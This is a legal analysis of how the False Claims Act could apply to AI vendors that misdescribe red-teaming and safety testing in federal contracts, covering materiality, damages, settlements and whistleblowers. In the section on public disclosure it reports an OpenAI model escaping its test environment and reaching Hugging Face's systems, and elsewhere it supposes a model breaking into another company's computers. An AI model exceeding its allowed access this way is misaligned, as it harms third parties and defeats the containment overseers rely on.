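The Department of Energy's contract clause goes further. In paragraph (e)(1), the parties agree that complying with the unbiased AI principles and the contract's "transparency obligations" is a material requirement and a condition of the government's duty to accept the work and pay for it. The clause lists the vendor's duties to document known risks and give notice of changes under "Transparency Artifacts," and its duty to describe red-teaming on request under "Enhanced Transparency." A vendor would therefore struggle to argue that a false description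 of its red-teaming falls outside the "transparency obligations."

The same clause gives the vendor an argument. When the department discovers a breach, it must first send a notice and give the vendor time to fix the problem, and it can withhold payment under this paragraph only if the vendor fails to do so. The department therefore seems to prefer having the problem fixed to keeping its money. The government's best answer is that this process depends on honest information, because a vendor that lies about its testing prevents the department from sending the notice.

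A signed label may be more useful in courts that require proof that the vendor knew the requirement was material. Most courts to address the issue since *Escobar* have required that proof, according to Covington's *An Underused Powerful Tool Can Fend Off False Claim Act Charges* (2026). A vendor that signed the Energy Department clause could hardly claim it didn't know the department cared about transparency.

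Baker Botts notes that GSA's March 2026 draft clause didn't mention the False Claims Act. If a contract has no wording on materiality, the government would have to prove from other evidence that the falsehood mattered to the buyer. The deadlines in the final GSA clause would help the government do this, because requiring notice within seven days when a vendor weakens its guardrails is some sign that the agency wants to know about such changes.

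### The comparison with diversity programs

The administration has been much more explicit about the Act in its rules on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Executive Order 14173, from January 2025, directed agencies to have contractors certify that they run no illegal DEI programs and agree that compliance with antidiscrimination law is material to payment under the Act. A March 2026 order led to a new contract clause, FAR 52.222-90, which prohibits contractors from treating people differently by race or ethnicity in hiring, contracting and training programs. A contractor that signs the clause "recognizes" that compliance is material to the government's payment decisions under 31 U.S.C. 3729(b)(4), the Act's definition of materiality.

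| Text | Wording on materiality | Cites the Act? | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memo M-26-04 | Agencies should identify relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment | No | Termination if the vendor refuses to correct the problem |
| Energy Department clause | Both sides agree that compliance is material and a condition of payment | No | Notice and time to fix the problem, then withheld payment or other remedies |
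| FAR 52.222-90 | Contractor recognizes that compliance is material to payment decisions | Yes | Cancellation, termination, suspension or a ban on new contracts |

The comparison shows that the government knows how to write the Act into a contract, so an AI vendor could argue that the Energy Department would have done so if it had wanted triple damages for a false safety report. But the Act can apply even if a contract doesn't mention it, and the department's wording covers payment more directly than OMB's.

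It is unclear how much a court should trust these labels. The Supreme Court warned that agencies might label every requirement a condition of payment, and an AI vendor could soon sign one contract with several clauses that are all labeled essential. A judge might reasonably treat those labels as boilerplate and look at whether the agency actually refuses to pay when a vendor violates the clauses.

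In *Supplement to the FAR Class Deviations*, Koses (2026) told GSA's contracting officers to make every effort to add the DEI clause to existing contracts by July 24, 2026, and to consider ending a contract if the contractor refused. These instructions are better evidence than GSA's label, although refusing to sign a clause isn't the same as violating it.

Courts have so far given AI vendors little guidance in these cases. IBM and Accenture both settled, so no judge had to decide whether their alleged conduct was material. Lawsuits against the 2025 order have mostly challenged it on constitutional grounds such as free speech. A court could uphold the government's right to demand a certification and still find that a particular false one was not material to its decision to pay.

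### Agencies that keep paying

A vendor's lawyers would probably start with the agency's payment records. Suppose the news reports that a vendor's model broke into another company's computers during a test, and agency officials read the story, ask no questions and renew the contract. If a relator later proves that the vendor misdescribed its containment measures, the vendor can argue that the agency showed it didn't care about containment when it renewed the contract.

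The Justice Department answered a similar argument in its Aerojet filing, writing that an agency that knows about some failures doesn't necessarily know about the ones in the lawsuit, or how serious they are. Nor does hearing an accusation mean that an agency knows it is true. When *Escobar* went back to the First Circuit, the court held that regulators who had heard complaints about the clinic did not yet have actual knowledge of its violations. Relators accuse hundreds of contractors a year, and the government can't cancel every contract they criticize.

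An agency may also keep paying because it has no good alternative. The department cited a case about supplies for American troops in a war zone, in which the judge gave continued payment less weight because the contract was so important. An agency whose analysts use a model every day might need months to replace it. During that time, it could pay the invoices while pressing the vendor to do the missing tests, and that pressure would suggest that the agency considered the tests important.

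The department made these arguments as a litigant, and they have limits. In its filing, it acknowledges three cases, involving Honeywell, Caddell Construction and Caltech, in which courts found no materiality because the government had learned of the conduct from several sources. A vendor whose failures had appeared in the news, in an official investigation and in its own reports to the agency would have a much better defense than Aerojet did.

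The appeals courts also disagree about what an agency's inaction means. In a First Circuit case, a relator alleged that a company had lied to get Food and Drug Administration approval for a medical device. The court upheld dismissal, partly because the FDA had left the approval in place after learning of the allegations. The Ninth Circuit declined to follow that reasoning in a case about a drug, since it would let a company defend itself with an approval it had allegedly obtained by fraud. An AI vendor whose model had passed a government review would therefore have a better chance of relying on the agency's inaction in a First Circuit court than in a Ninth Circuit one.

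Agencies can also show that they don't care about a document by ignoring it. In *United States ex rel. Kelly v. Serco* (2017), a contractor allegedly sent the Department of Homeland Security progress reports in the wrong format. The Ninth Circuit held that the reports weren't material to payment because the department had found them unhelpful and didn't use them. The same could easily happen with a system card. If an official requests one because OMB says to, files it and never reads it, a false statement in it will be hard to connect to any payment.

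### Known flaws and unwanted safeguards

Agencies buy language models knowing that the models make mistakes. The Energy Department clause describes a model's outputs as advisory and requires the vendor to document its known failure modes. A vendor could argue that a buyer willing to accept that unreliability wouldn't have rejected the model over one missing test.

This argument works well against a relator who complains that the model was imperfect, but less well when the vendor has lied about how it tested for flaws. A department that accepts a known risk can limit what the model does or have a person check its work, but it can't choose those safeguards sensibly if the vendor has hidden which versions it tested. Shubb's answer to Aerojet applies here too, since a buyer that doesn't expect perfection may still care how far the product falls short.

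The government's hostility to some safety measures may be a bigger obstacle. GSA's March 2026 draft would bar AI systems from refusing to produce outputs because of the vendor's "discretionary policies." Baker Botts understood this to target filters, system prompts and restrictions on use. The week GSA published the draft, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop safety restrictions on military use of its models. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, a month after a California court found a parallel one unconstitutional.

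A vendor accused of exaggerating its safeguards could tell a jury that the government threatened to stop buying from a company because its models had too many restrictions. The vendor would argue that the government therefore can't claim it would have refused to pay for a model with too few.

The government's best reply is that an agency can want fewer restrictions and still want accurate information. A military office that removes a vendor's filters may need accurate test results even more, because it can no longer count on the filters to stop a dangerous output. The GSA draft itself reserved a right to test models for safety at any time. Materiality also depends on the agency that received the false statement, so the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic is weak evidence of what an Energy Department contracting officer would have done.

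This reply is weaker when the government may not have wanted the feature the vendor lied about. Suppose a vendor tells a Pentagon office that its model refuses 98% of requests to write malware, when the true figure is 60%. If the office had asked for a model that would write malware, the lie might have made the product less attractive. The government would have a stronger case if the lie concerned something it clearly wanted, such as protection against theft of the model's weights or a test of whether the model obeys its operators.

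### Whether the untested versions mattered

In the hypothetical $12 million contract, the company falsely told the Energy Department that it had red-teamed all nine versions of its model, when it had skipped four. The contract makes the company's transparency obligations a condition of payment, which favors the government. The gap is also too large to dismiss as a technicality, especially since the department started with one of the skipped versions.

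It is harder to judge whether the falsehood went to the essence of the bargain. The department was paying for a working model and got one, and the clause never required red-teaming. But the contracting officer asked about red-teaming nine times. If the officer read each answer before approving the update, that would be good evidence the answers mattered. If an automated system sent the question and nobody read the replies, the company could compare those replies to the reports in *Serco*. The department's instructions to its staff would help the government a little, because they call for validation testing before an AI system goes into operation.

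The department paid all 24 invoices, but it didn't know about the skipped tests, so those payments don't show whether the tests mattered to its decision to pay. Its handling of other AI contracts would be more informative. The company would have a strong defense if the department regularly installed updates the same day and paid in full after other vendors admitted they hadn't red-teamed them. The government's best evidence would be that the department held back such updates until the vendors tested them.

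Now suppose a tester proves to the contracting officer, just after the fifteenth invoice, that the company skipped the tests. The department says nothing and pays the remaining nine invoices, worth $4.5 million. That money would be very hard to recover under the Act, and the company would argue that the department would have paid the first 15 invoices even if it had known about the skipped tests. The department could protect its case by sending a notice of noncompliance and demanding the missing tests, even if it needed the model too much to stop paying.

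## What an AI vendor would have to pay

A company that loses a False Claims Act case owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim:

*Liability = (3 × loss) + (number of false claims × penalty)*

The U.S. Code (2020) sets a penalty of $5,000 to $10,000 per claim, but inflation adjustments have since almost tripled those amounts. Sidley Austin's *Department of Justice Announces 2025 Inflationary Adjustments to FCA Penalties* (2025) puts the range at $14,308 to $28,619 for penalties assessed after July 3, 2025. ArentFox Schiff's *Baseline, Not a Finish Line* (2026), a mid-2026 review, gives the same figures. The judge picks an amount within the range and can also lower the damages multiplier from three to as little as two for a company that promptly reports itself and cooperates.

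Each false claim carries its own penalty, so a vendor that bills monthly risks 12 times as many penalties as one that bills once a year. The count can differ for a company that sells through someone else. In *Bornstein*, the Supreme Court case about falsely marked electron tubes, the main contractor sent the Army 35 invoices, but the Court imposed only three penalties on the subcontractor, one for each of its shipments. An AI developer that gave a reseller one false system card could argue that it owes one penalty, however many invoices the reseller sent.

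### How courts measure the loss

Suppose an agency buys a model that the vendor falsely said it had red-teamed. The agency may have lost only the difference in value between a tested model and the untested one it received. Or it may have lost the whole price, if the model was useless to it or if it would not have bought the model had it known the truth.

In *Bornstein*, the Court measured the government's loss as the market value the tubes would have had if they had met the specifications, minus the market value of the tubes the Army got and kept. The Court also said that the multiplier applies before subtracting any money the defendant has already paid back. If an AI vendor caused a loss of $1.2 million and had refunded $1 million before the lawsuit, it would still owe $2.6 million ($3.6 million minus the refund), rather than three times the remaining $200,000.

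The leading modern case is the D.C. appeals court's *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had hired the company (SAIC) to advise it on recycling slightly radioactive material. SAIC said it had no conflicts of interest, but it had business ties to companies with a stake in the outcome. The trial judge told the jury to ignore the value of SAIC's work in calculating damages. The jury awarded everything the commission had paid, nearly $2 million, and the judge tripled it.

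The appeals court threw out the award. It held that the government must show that the work it received was worth less than the work it was promised, as well as that it would have withheld payment had it known the truth. The government can still recover the full price under this rule if it proves that the work had no value. Advice from an expert with a conflict of interest might be worthless to a regulator that needed to show the public it had been impartial, but it's harder to argue that a model was worthless if an agency's staff used it every day for two years.

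Some courts award the full price more readily when the government was funding a program rather than buying a product. In *United States ex rel. Longhi v. Lithium Power Technologies* (2009), a company had won federal research grants for small businesses by misdescribing its history and facilities. The company said it had done the research, but the Fifth Circuit upheld damages of three times the full grants, partly because the government had received no tangible product and had wanted the money to go to an eligible business. An AI company that lied to get a safety research grant would face the same argument. A company selling access to a model would have a better chance of getting credit for what it delivered.

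Neither measure clearly covers the harm that an untested model might later cause. In *United States v. Aerodex* (1972), the Fifth Circuit held that damages under the Act did not include the cost of removing mislabeled bearings from military aircraft engines. If a vendor skipped a test and its model later wiped an agency's files, the agency might have to recover the cost of restoring them through a separate contract claim, where it would not be tripled.

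In the Georgia Tech case, the Justice Department claimed that the Pentagon had received work of "diminished or no value," so it could argue for either measure of damages. The department settled for $875,000, although it had alleged that the university held more than $1.6 billion in government contracts. Hogan Lovells reads this as a sign that the government accepted that it had received something of value. That may be right, but the settlement doesn't prove it, because the $1.6 billion presumably included many contracts that weren't in dispute.

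### The $12 million contract under both measures

In the hypothetical Energy Department contract, the vendor skipped red-teaming on four of nine versions of its model and sent 24 invoices of $500,000 each. The table assumes that the government proves liability and that the missing tests reduced the value of the service by 10% or 100%. The last two rows assume that the vendor learned of the skipped tests just after the tenth invoice, so only the remaining 14 invoices count.

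| Measure of loss | Loss | Three times the loss | Total with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the price, 24 invoices | $1.2 million | $3.6 million | $3.94 million to $4.29 million |
| Full price, 24 invoices | $12 million | $36 million | $36.34 million to $36.69 million |
| 10% of the price, 14 invoices | $700,000 | $2.1 million | $2.30 million to $2.50 million |
| Full price, 14 invoices | $7 million | $21 million | $21.20 million to $21.40 million |

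The total varies about ninefold with the measure of damages, but by less than $350,000 between the lowest and highest penalties. Lawyers on both sides would therefore focus mostly on the model's value.

The 10% is an assumption, and in a real case the government would need evidence for its number. It might find a competitor that charges less for an untested model, or an email in which the department asked for a discount because another vendor had skipped its tests. It might also use the cost of the missing work. If outside specialists would have charged $100,000 to red-team each version, four skipped tests would make the loss $400,000 and the tripled amount $1.2 million. The loss would be much easier to prove if the contract priced red-teaming separately, because the department would have paid a stated price for four tests it never got.

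The vendor could try to reduce the loss to zero by running the missing tests during the lawsuit. If all four versions passed, it would argue that the department had received the model it was promised. The department would reply that it had paid for assurance at the time, and had let its staff rely on the model for months without it. I doubt every judge would see this the same way. Even with no loss, the vendor would owe 24 penalties, totaling $343,392 to $686,856.

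### What companies have paid in settlements

Settlements rarely reach triple damages. Some agreements state how much of the payment is restitution, which roughly indicates the government's estimate of its loss. Dividing the total payment by the restitution gives the multiple the company paid.

| Company | Total | Restitution | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illumina | $9.8 million | $4.3 million | 2.3 |
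| MORSECORP | $4.6 million | $2.3 million | 2.0 |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | $8.4 million | $4.2 million | 2.0 |
| Aero Turbine and Gallant | $1.75 million | $1.15 million | 1.5 |

The Illumina figures come from the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* with the company, and the MORSECORP figures come from the Department of Justice's (2025) agreement with that company. The Raytheon figures come from AFOSI's *Price of Fraud*, an article from the Air Force's investigative office. The article describes the $4.2 million paid on top of restitution as interest, but it looks much more like ordinary doubling of damages because it exactly equals the restitution.

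Cleary Gottlieb's *A Tale of Two Investigations* (2025) compares the settlements with the highest and lowest multiples, Illumina's and Aero Turbine's, which the department announced on the same day. Aero Turbine, which repairs jet engines for the Air Force, and its investor Gallant had reported themselves, but nothing in the Illumina papers suggests that Illumina did. Mintz says the typical multiple is two and thinks Illumina's higher one may mean that the department considered its conduct especially bad. Four settlements are too few to tell these explanations apart. The companies also negotiate the restitution figure, which affects their taxes because they can generally deduct restitution but not the punitive part of a settlement.

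At a multiple of two, the vendor in the $12 million example would pay $2.4 million for a 10% loss and $24 million for the full price. The smaller amount seems closer to past practice. In the MORSECORP case, restitution was about 2% of the more than $100 million in federal work that the relator alleged the company had received, although some of that work may have been unrelated to the missing security.

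### Contracts for a dollar or less

Tripling the damages adds almost nothing when the price is close to zero. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that Anthropic would offer its Claude models to all three branches of government for $1 under OneGov, GSA's program of government-wide discounts on technology. OpenAI charged $1 per agency.

Both of those offers have ended, but others like them remain. GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list last updated on November 25, 2026, shows these terms:

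| Developer | Price to federal agencies | Available until |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% off usage | January 2029 |
| OpenAI | 50% off usage | December 2028 |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 |

Will (2026) reports in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* that Google's offer had expired in mid-November before the company extended it a second time.

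Suppose a vendor lies about its testing to sell an agency a year of access for $1, and sends one invoice. Three times the agency's loss is at most $3, even if the model was worthless. With the penalty, the vendor owes between $14,311 and $28,622. If it did the same with 50 agencies, sending each one invoice, it would owe about $715,000 to $1.43 million, nearly all of it in penalties.

Courts have upheld penalties far larger than the government's loss. In *Yates v. Pinellas Hematology & Oncology* (2021), a jury found that a Florida medical practice had cost Medicare $755.54 through 214 false claims. The Eleventh Circuit upheld a judgment of about $1.18 million and rejected the argument that it was an unconstitutionally excessive fine. But that total depended on the number of claims, and a vendor that charges an agency $1 a year has little reason to send more than one invoice. A vendor that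 gave its model away and never asked for payment might not have submitted any claims.

The government could try to measure its loss by the model's value instead of its price, since *Bornstein* compared market values. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reports that OpenAI is waiving a license fee of $15 per user per month. At that rate, a year of access for 10,000 employees would be worth $1.8 million. If missing tests reduced that value by 10%, the loss would be $180,000 and the tripled amount $540,000, even if the agency had paid only $1. A judge might well be reluctant to award that much, because the agency would recover far more than it spent.

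The new usage-based deals make the problem smaller. Agencies now pay OpenAI and Anthropic by the token, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes, and Anthropic's agreement has no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). An agency that spent $1 million on tokens over a year and lost 10% of their value could recover $300,000 plus penalties. A false statement from the $1 period could also cost the vendor more if it repeated the statement to win paid work, because the later invoices would be for much more than $1.

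### Compared with a developer's revenue

In a securities filing of November 2, 2026, Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter, or about $185 million a day. At that rate, the vendor in the $12 million example would take in enough to cover the 10% judgment in about half an hour and the full-price judgment in under five hours.

Larger contracts would produce larger judgments. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s GSA seals major Google contract offering Gemini AI to agencies* mentions Pentagon contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. Tripled damages on $200 million would be $600 million, a little over three days of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. That is close to a worst case for one such contract, because the government would have to spend the full $200 million and prove that the model was worthless. If it lost only 10% of that amount,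 the total would be $60 million.

A small reseller could owe far more than it earned, because damages under the Act are based on the government's loss, not the defendant's profit. A reseller that kept 5% of the $12 million contract would earn $600,000. If it knew the testing statement was false, it could owe $3.6 million before penalties, six times what it made on the deal. Damages are therefore likely to worry resellers and specialized AI contractors more than the largest developers.

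### Costs beyond the judgment

A losing defendant must also pay the relator's reasonable legal fees and expenses, which are separate from the relator's share. Illumina's $9.8 million settlement included $1.9 million for the relator, Erica Lenore, but the company resolved her claims for legal fees and retaliation in a separate agreement. Illumina also owed interest at 4.33% from March 2025 until it paid.

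The company also pays its own lawyers and can't charge the government for them. Illumina agreed not to charge any federal contract for its internal investigation, its legal defense, its corrective work or the settlement itself. If it had already billed the government for any of these, it had 90 days to identify the charges and repay them. This condition matters most to contractors whose contracts reimburse their costs, and would matter less to an AI vendor that sells tokens at a fixed price.

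The Illumina agreement settled the government's monetary claims over the conduct, but the government kept the right to bring criminal charges, to pursue individuals, and to seek compensation for injuries, property damage and other indirect harm. Every agency also kept its power to suspend or debar the company, which would exclude it from new federal contracts. A suspension is temporary, usually lasting while an investigation continues, and a debarment generally lasts up to three years.

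For a developer with large federal sales, exclusion could easily cost more than the judgment. If debarment cost it a $200 million contract, the lost revenue would be more than five times the full-price judgment in the example. Under procurement rules, agencies should use exclusion to protect the government, not to punish vendors, so a vendor that had replaced the responsible managers and run the missing tests could argue that it no longer posed a risk. An agency head can also make an exception for a compelling reason, and an agency whose staff depended on the model would have an incentive to find one.

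## Who would bring the case and who could stop it

In the $12 million example, the Energy Department might never find out about the skipped tests on its own, because the evidence is inside the company. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes "systemic opacity" in key areas of the AI industry, including pre-deployment testing. It recommends whistleblower protections partly for that reason.

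An outside evaluator could sue, as could the company's own testers, because the False Claims Act doesn't require a relator to have worked for the defendant. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that developers often let researchers at independent organizations test a model before release, and that these researchers may notice a developer reporting its results selectively.

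Brenna Jenny, the political appointee who oversees enforcement of the Act, said in January 2026 that whistleblowers continued to play a large role in the Justice Department's cybersecurity cases, according to Akin's *Top DOJ False Claims Act Official Confirms 'Significant Upward Trajectory'* (2026). She described those cases as "premised on misrepresentations." A safety researcher who knows both what the company did and what it told the agency could supply evidence of a misrepresentation.

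### What a safety researcher could gain or lose

Philip Root, ILC Dover's former director of cybersecurity, will receive $2.35 million of the company's $13 million settlement, Starks reports. That is about 18%, near the low end of the range for cases the government joins. Brian Markus received 29% of the Aerojet Rocketdyne settlement, but he had to take that case to trial without the government.

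The table shows what a researcher might receive if the vendor in the $12 million example settled for twice the government's loss, the usual multiple.

| Government's loss | Settlement | Researcher's share if the government joins | Researcher's share if it declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the price | $2.4 million | $360,000 to $600,000 | $600,000 to $720,000 |
| Full price | $24 million | $3.6 million to $6 million | $6 million to $7.2 million |

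The first row is closer to how the cybersecurity cases have turned out. At Root's percentage, the researcher would get about $434,000, probably after years of waiting. Relators' lawyers usually work for part of the award, and if the lawyer took 40%, the researcher would keep about $260,000 before tax.

Some AI employees have far more than that at stake. In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A researcher with similar holdings would be risking more than four times the $434,000 award, which is far from certain. If the chance of winning were one in four, the award's expected value would be about $110,000.

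A larger contract could change the calculation. On a $200 million contract, a 10% loss doubled in settlement would come to $40 million, and the relator's 18% share would be $7.2 million. However, contract size has been a poor guide to what relators get. According to Hogan Lovells, the relator against Raytheon alleged that the company had received more than $30 billion in relevant contracts, but the case settled for $8.4 million.

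The reward would probably tempt people who have already left an AI company more than those who still work there. It may also do more to persuade a lawyer to take the case than to persuade a researcher to speak up. Kokotajlo, for example, risked his equity with no reward on offer. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns.

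A relator who loses rarely has to pay the company's legal fees. According to the law firm Eimer Stahl, when the government has declined a case, a court can award those fees only if the claims were clearly frivolous, clearly vexatious or brought mainly to harass. The relator's own role in the fraud can be a bigger problem. A court can reduce the share of the recovery that goes to a relator who planned and initiated the violation, and a relator convicted of a crime for their part in it gets nothing. A tester who objected to skipping the tests and was overruled would therefore make a better relator than the manager who decided to skip them.

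### Protection from retaliation

Section 3730(h) of the Act prohibits a company from firing, demoting, threatening or harassing employees, contractors or agents because they tried to stop a violation. Victims of retaliation have three years to sue and can win reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees. They don't have to file a qui tam suit first.

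The employee must show that the Act protected what they did, that the employer knew about it, and that it caused the retaliation. Brook Jackson's case, which the Fifth Circuit decided on November 13, 2026, is a warning to safety researchers. Ventavia, which ran three sites in Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial, hired Jackson as a regional director in September 2020. During her two weeks there, she repeatedly told her supervisors about departures from the trial's protocol, recommended pausing enrollment, and finally contacted the Food and Drug Administration. Ventavia fired her the same day, saying she was not a "good fit."

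In *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, the trial judge dismissed Jackson's retaliation claim, finding that she had not adequately alleged that the False Claims Act protected her complaints or that Ventavia knew they were protected. Willett (2026) upheld the dismissal.

An AI safety researcher's complaint could easily have the same problem. If the researcher tells a manager that the company hasn't tested a model enough, the company can say it understood this as a disagreement about safety. That would be much harder to say if the researcher had written, "We told the Energy Department that we red-teamed version 3, and we didn't."

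Another federal law, 41 U.S.C. 4712, may suit safety complaints better. Gitau and colleagues cite it as a model because it already protects employees of federal contractors and subcontractors who report wrongdoing. It covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, if the employee tells an appropriate person such as an inspector general, a member of Congress or a manager responsible for investigating misconduct. A researcher at an AI company with a federal contract might be protected even if nobody had lied to the agency.

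### Confidentiality agreements

A confidentiality agreement doesn't prevent a relator from suing and giving the government evidence, but the vendor may countersue for breach if the relator takes too much material.

Courts often refuse to enforce confidentiality agreements against relators who took only documents reasonably related to their claims, because enforcement would help companies hide fraud. In the leading cautionary case, *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, upheld a judgment against a relator who had copied almost 11 gigabytes of company files. The court left open whether it would excuse someone who took less, but said that person would have to justify why taking the documents was reasonably necessary for the suit.

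A researcher who kept the testing schedule, the logs for one version and the vendor's answer to the agency could make that argument. Someone who downloaded the whole evaluation database would find it very hard to make, and someone who took the model's weights would find it harder still.

Companies may also ask departing employees to give up all legal claims in exchange for severance or equity. In 1995 the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce such a release against a relator whose allegations the government hadn't known about, because the government might otherwise never have learned of the fraud. Two years later it enforced one in a case the government had already investigated. A researcher who signs a release without having told the government anything may therefore still be able to sue.

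### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect researchers who report dangers that are not yet illegal. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law involving AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. They could report to regulators, the Justice Department, Congress or a manager with authority to act. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first.

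The protections remain a proposal. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill on May 15, 2025, and the Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical language as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). A separate House discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Rep. Obernolte's office, 2026), also has a section against retaliation.

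Gitau and colleagues support the Senate bill but see gaps in it. An evaluator who works for an independent organization may not count as the developer's employee or contractor. The bill provides double back pay but doesn't mention equity, and case law on unvested shares is unsettled. It also wouldn't stop a company from retaliating through an employee's visa. The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" could do the most damage, because a company might point to any response, even a weak one, and argue that the employee's report wasn't protected.

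The bill would add little for a researcher who can prove that the company lied to a federal customer. Section 3730(h) already protects that person from retaliation, and the bill offers no share of a recovery. The bill would matter more to a researcher who sees a danger but doesn't know what the sales team told the agency. It would also make retaliation easier to prove, since employees would need to show only that their report contributed to their punishment. Several appeals courts require more under the False Claims Act.

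### Describing the fraud in detail

Rule 9(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires anyone alleging fraud to describe it "with particularity," which usually means saying who made the false statement, when, to whom, and why it was false. An AI tester may find much of this easy because they can name the model version, the date of the missing test and the manager who signed the summary.

The invoices may be harder to describe, since testers seldom see what their company bills. Appeals courts disagree about how much a relator must know about them. In 2009, the Fifth Circuit allowed a complaint that described a scheme in detail and gave reliable signs that the company had billed for it, even though the complaint didn't include the contents of any bill. Some courts have demanded more. A tester could find some of the information in public spending records, which often show how much an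 agency has committed to a contract and when.

### Filing before anyone else

The first-to-file rule bars a private person from bringing a related suit based on the same facts while an earlier one is pending. If five testers know that nobody red-teamed version 3 and one of them sues, the other four generally can't bring their own cases. All five could instead file together, as the two relators against Georgia Tech did. The rule encourages insiders to sue quickly, perhaps before the company has had time to address an internal complaint.

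Complaints start out under seal, so the testers can't check whether a colleague has already filed, and neither can the public. None of the cybersecurity settlements in the table was with a developer of large AI models, but a relator may still have sued one. Given how long the cybersecurity suits took to settle, a relator who sued an AI vendor soon after OMB's memo of December 2025 could easily still be waiting for the Justice Department to decide whether to join.

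### Facts that are already public

The public disclosure bar is meant to stop people from collecting rewards for telling the government about information that is already public. A court must dismiss a qui tam claim if substantially the same allegations or transactions have already appeared in the news media, in certain federal reports, audits and investigations, or in a federal hearing in which the government took part. The bar doesn't apply if the government opposes dismissal, if the relator is an "original source," or if the Justice Department brings the suit itself.

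AI developers publish a lot about their models, so the public disclosure bar could matter more for them than for a defense contractor whose security plan isn't public. Some courts treat a company's own website as news media, so a system card posted there might count as a public disclosure. But publishing a false statement doesn't disclose the fraud. Many courts ask whether the public already had both the false statement and the facts that contradict it. If a system card says the company red-teamed version 4, and only the company's logs show that it didn't, the bar shouldn't stop a tester who reveals the logs from suing.

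The tester would find it harder to bring the case after a newspaper reported that the company had lied about the test. To qualify as an original source, the tester would generally need independent knowledge that materially adds to the public story, and would have to give it to the government before suing. The missing test logs and the manager's emails could well be enough. The tester would also qualify if they had gone to the government before the newspaper published its story.

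Incidents could produce many of these disputes. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After a similar incident, a relator might sue the developer, alleging that it had lied to an agency about containment. The public disclosure bar would probably end the case if the relator had only read about the escape and compared it with the developer's published claims. An engineer who had warned about that weakness beforehand would have a much better chance.

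Law360's *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave* reports that relators increasingly use AI to search public data for possible violations, and that the resulting surge in complaints may expose more companies to false allegations. The same tools could compare every version of a system card with a developer's release notes and federal contracts. They might find, for example, that an agency received a model two weeks before the date the card gives for its safety tests. That would be a useful lead for an investigator, but a relator relying entirely on public documents would face the public disclosure bar and would still have to show what the vendor told the agency.

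### The government's power to end a suit

The government can end a relator's case even when the relator has good evidence. In *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023), a doctor alleged that a consulting company had helped hospitals overcharge Medicare. The Justice Department declined to join, and he litigated alone for years before the department decided the case was not worth the burden of producing documents.

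The Supreme Court held that the government can dismiss a qui tam suit over the relator's objection if it intervenes, even long after it first declined to do so. A court should nearly always grant the government's request to dismiss if the government reasonably argues that the suit's burdens outweigh its benefits. A relator can't defeat the request just by credibly arguing that the suit would succeed.

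Jackson alleged in her vaccine suit that false trial data had led the FDA to authorize Pfizer's vaccine and the government to buy it. The Justice Department declined to join the case while it was under seal, but later intervened to dismiss it. The department argued that her claims lacked merit and conflicted with public-health policy, and that continuing the case would burden the FDA and other agencies. The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal, which bars Jackson, but not the government, from bringing the claims again.

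The department could make similar arguments in a case against an AI vendor. It might say that a suit over red-teaming conflicts with the administration's policy on AI, or would force an agency to hand over records about how its analysts use the model. Under *Polansky*, a judge who disagreed with the policy would have little room to deny a motion to dismiss. A vendor whose model an agency can't easily replace might ask the department to seek dismissal, and the agency might support the request.

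The Justice Department's priorities can also change during a case. A case that takes four years will span a presidential election, so different officials may decide how to handle it. Cybersecurity enforcement continued through the last change of administration and then grew, but the department has never announced a similar program for AI safety statements. Whether it joins a case could also depend on the vendor's relationship with the administration.

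The department's May 2026 guidance also changed how government lawyers decide which cases to join, but only in suits over state-run benefit programs. *Accelerating Review and Enhancing Enforcement in Benefits Fraud Matters* (Shumate, 2026) requires them to finish their first review within 60 days where practicable, and within 120 days in every case. They must then let the relator proceed, investigate further or seek dismissal. If they investigate, they get 120 days and need a senior official's approval for more time.

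The memo's criteria suggest how the department might treat an AI case if it extended the policy. The department prefers to let relators handle cases that are not novel or complex, are supported by inside information or other evidence, and involve potential damages below $10 million. The $12 million example would fall below that limit if the government lost 10% of the price, because tripled damages would be $3.6 million. But the first suit over AI safety testing would be novel, so the department would have reason to keep control of it.

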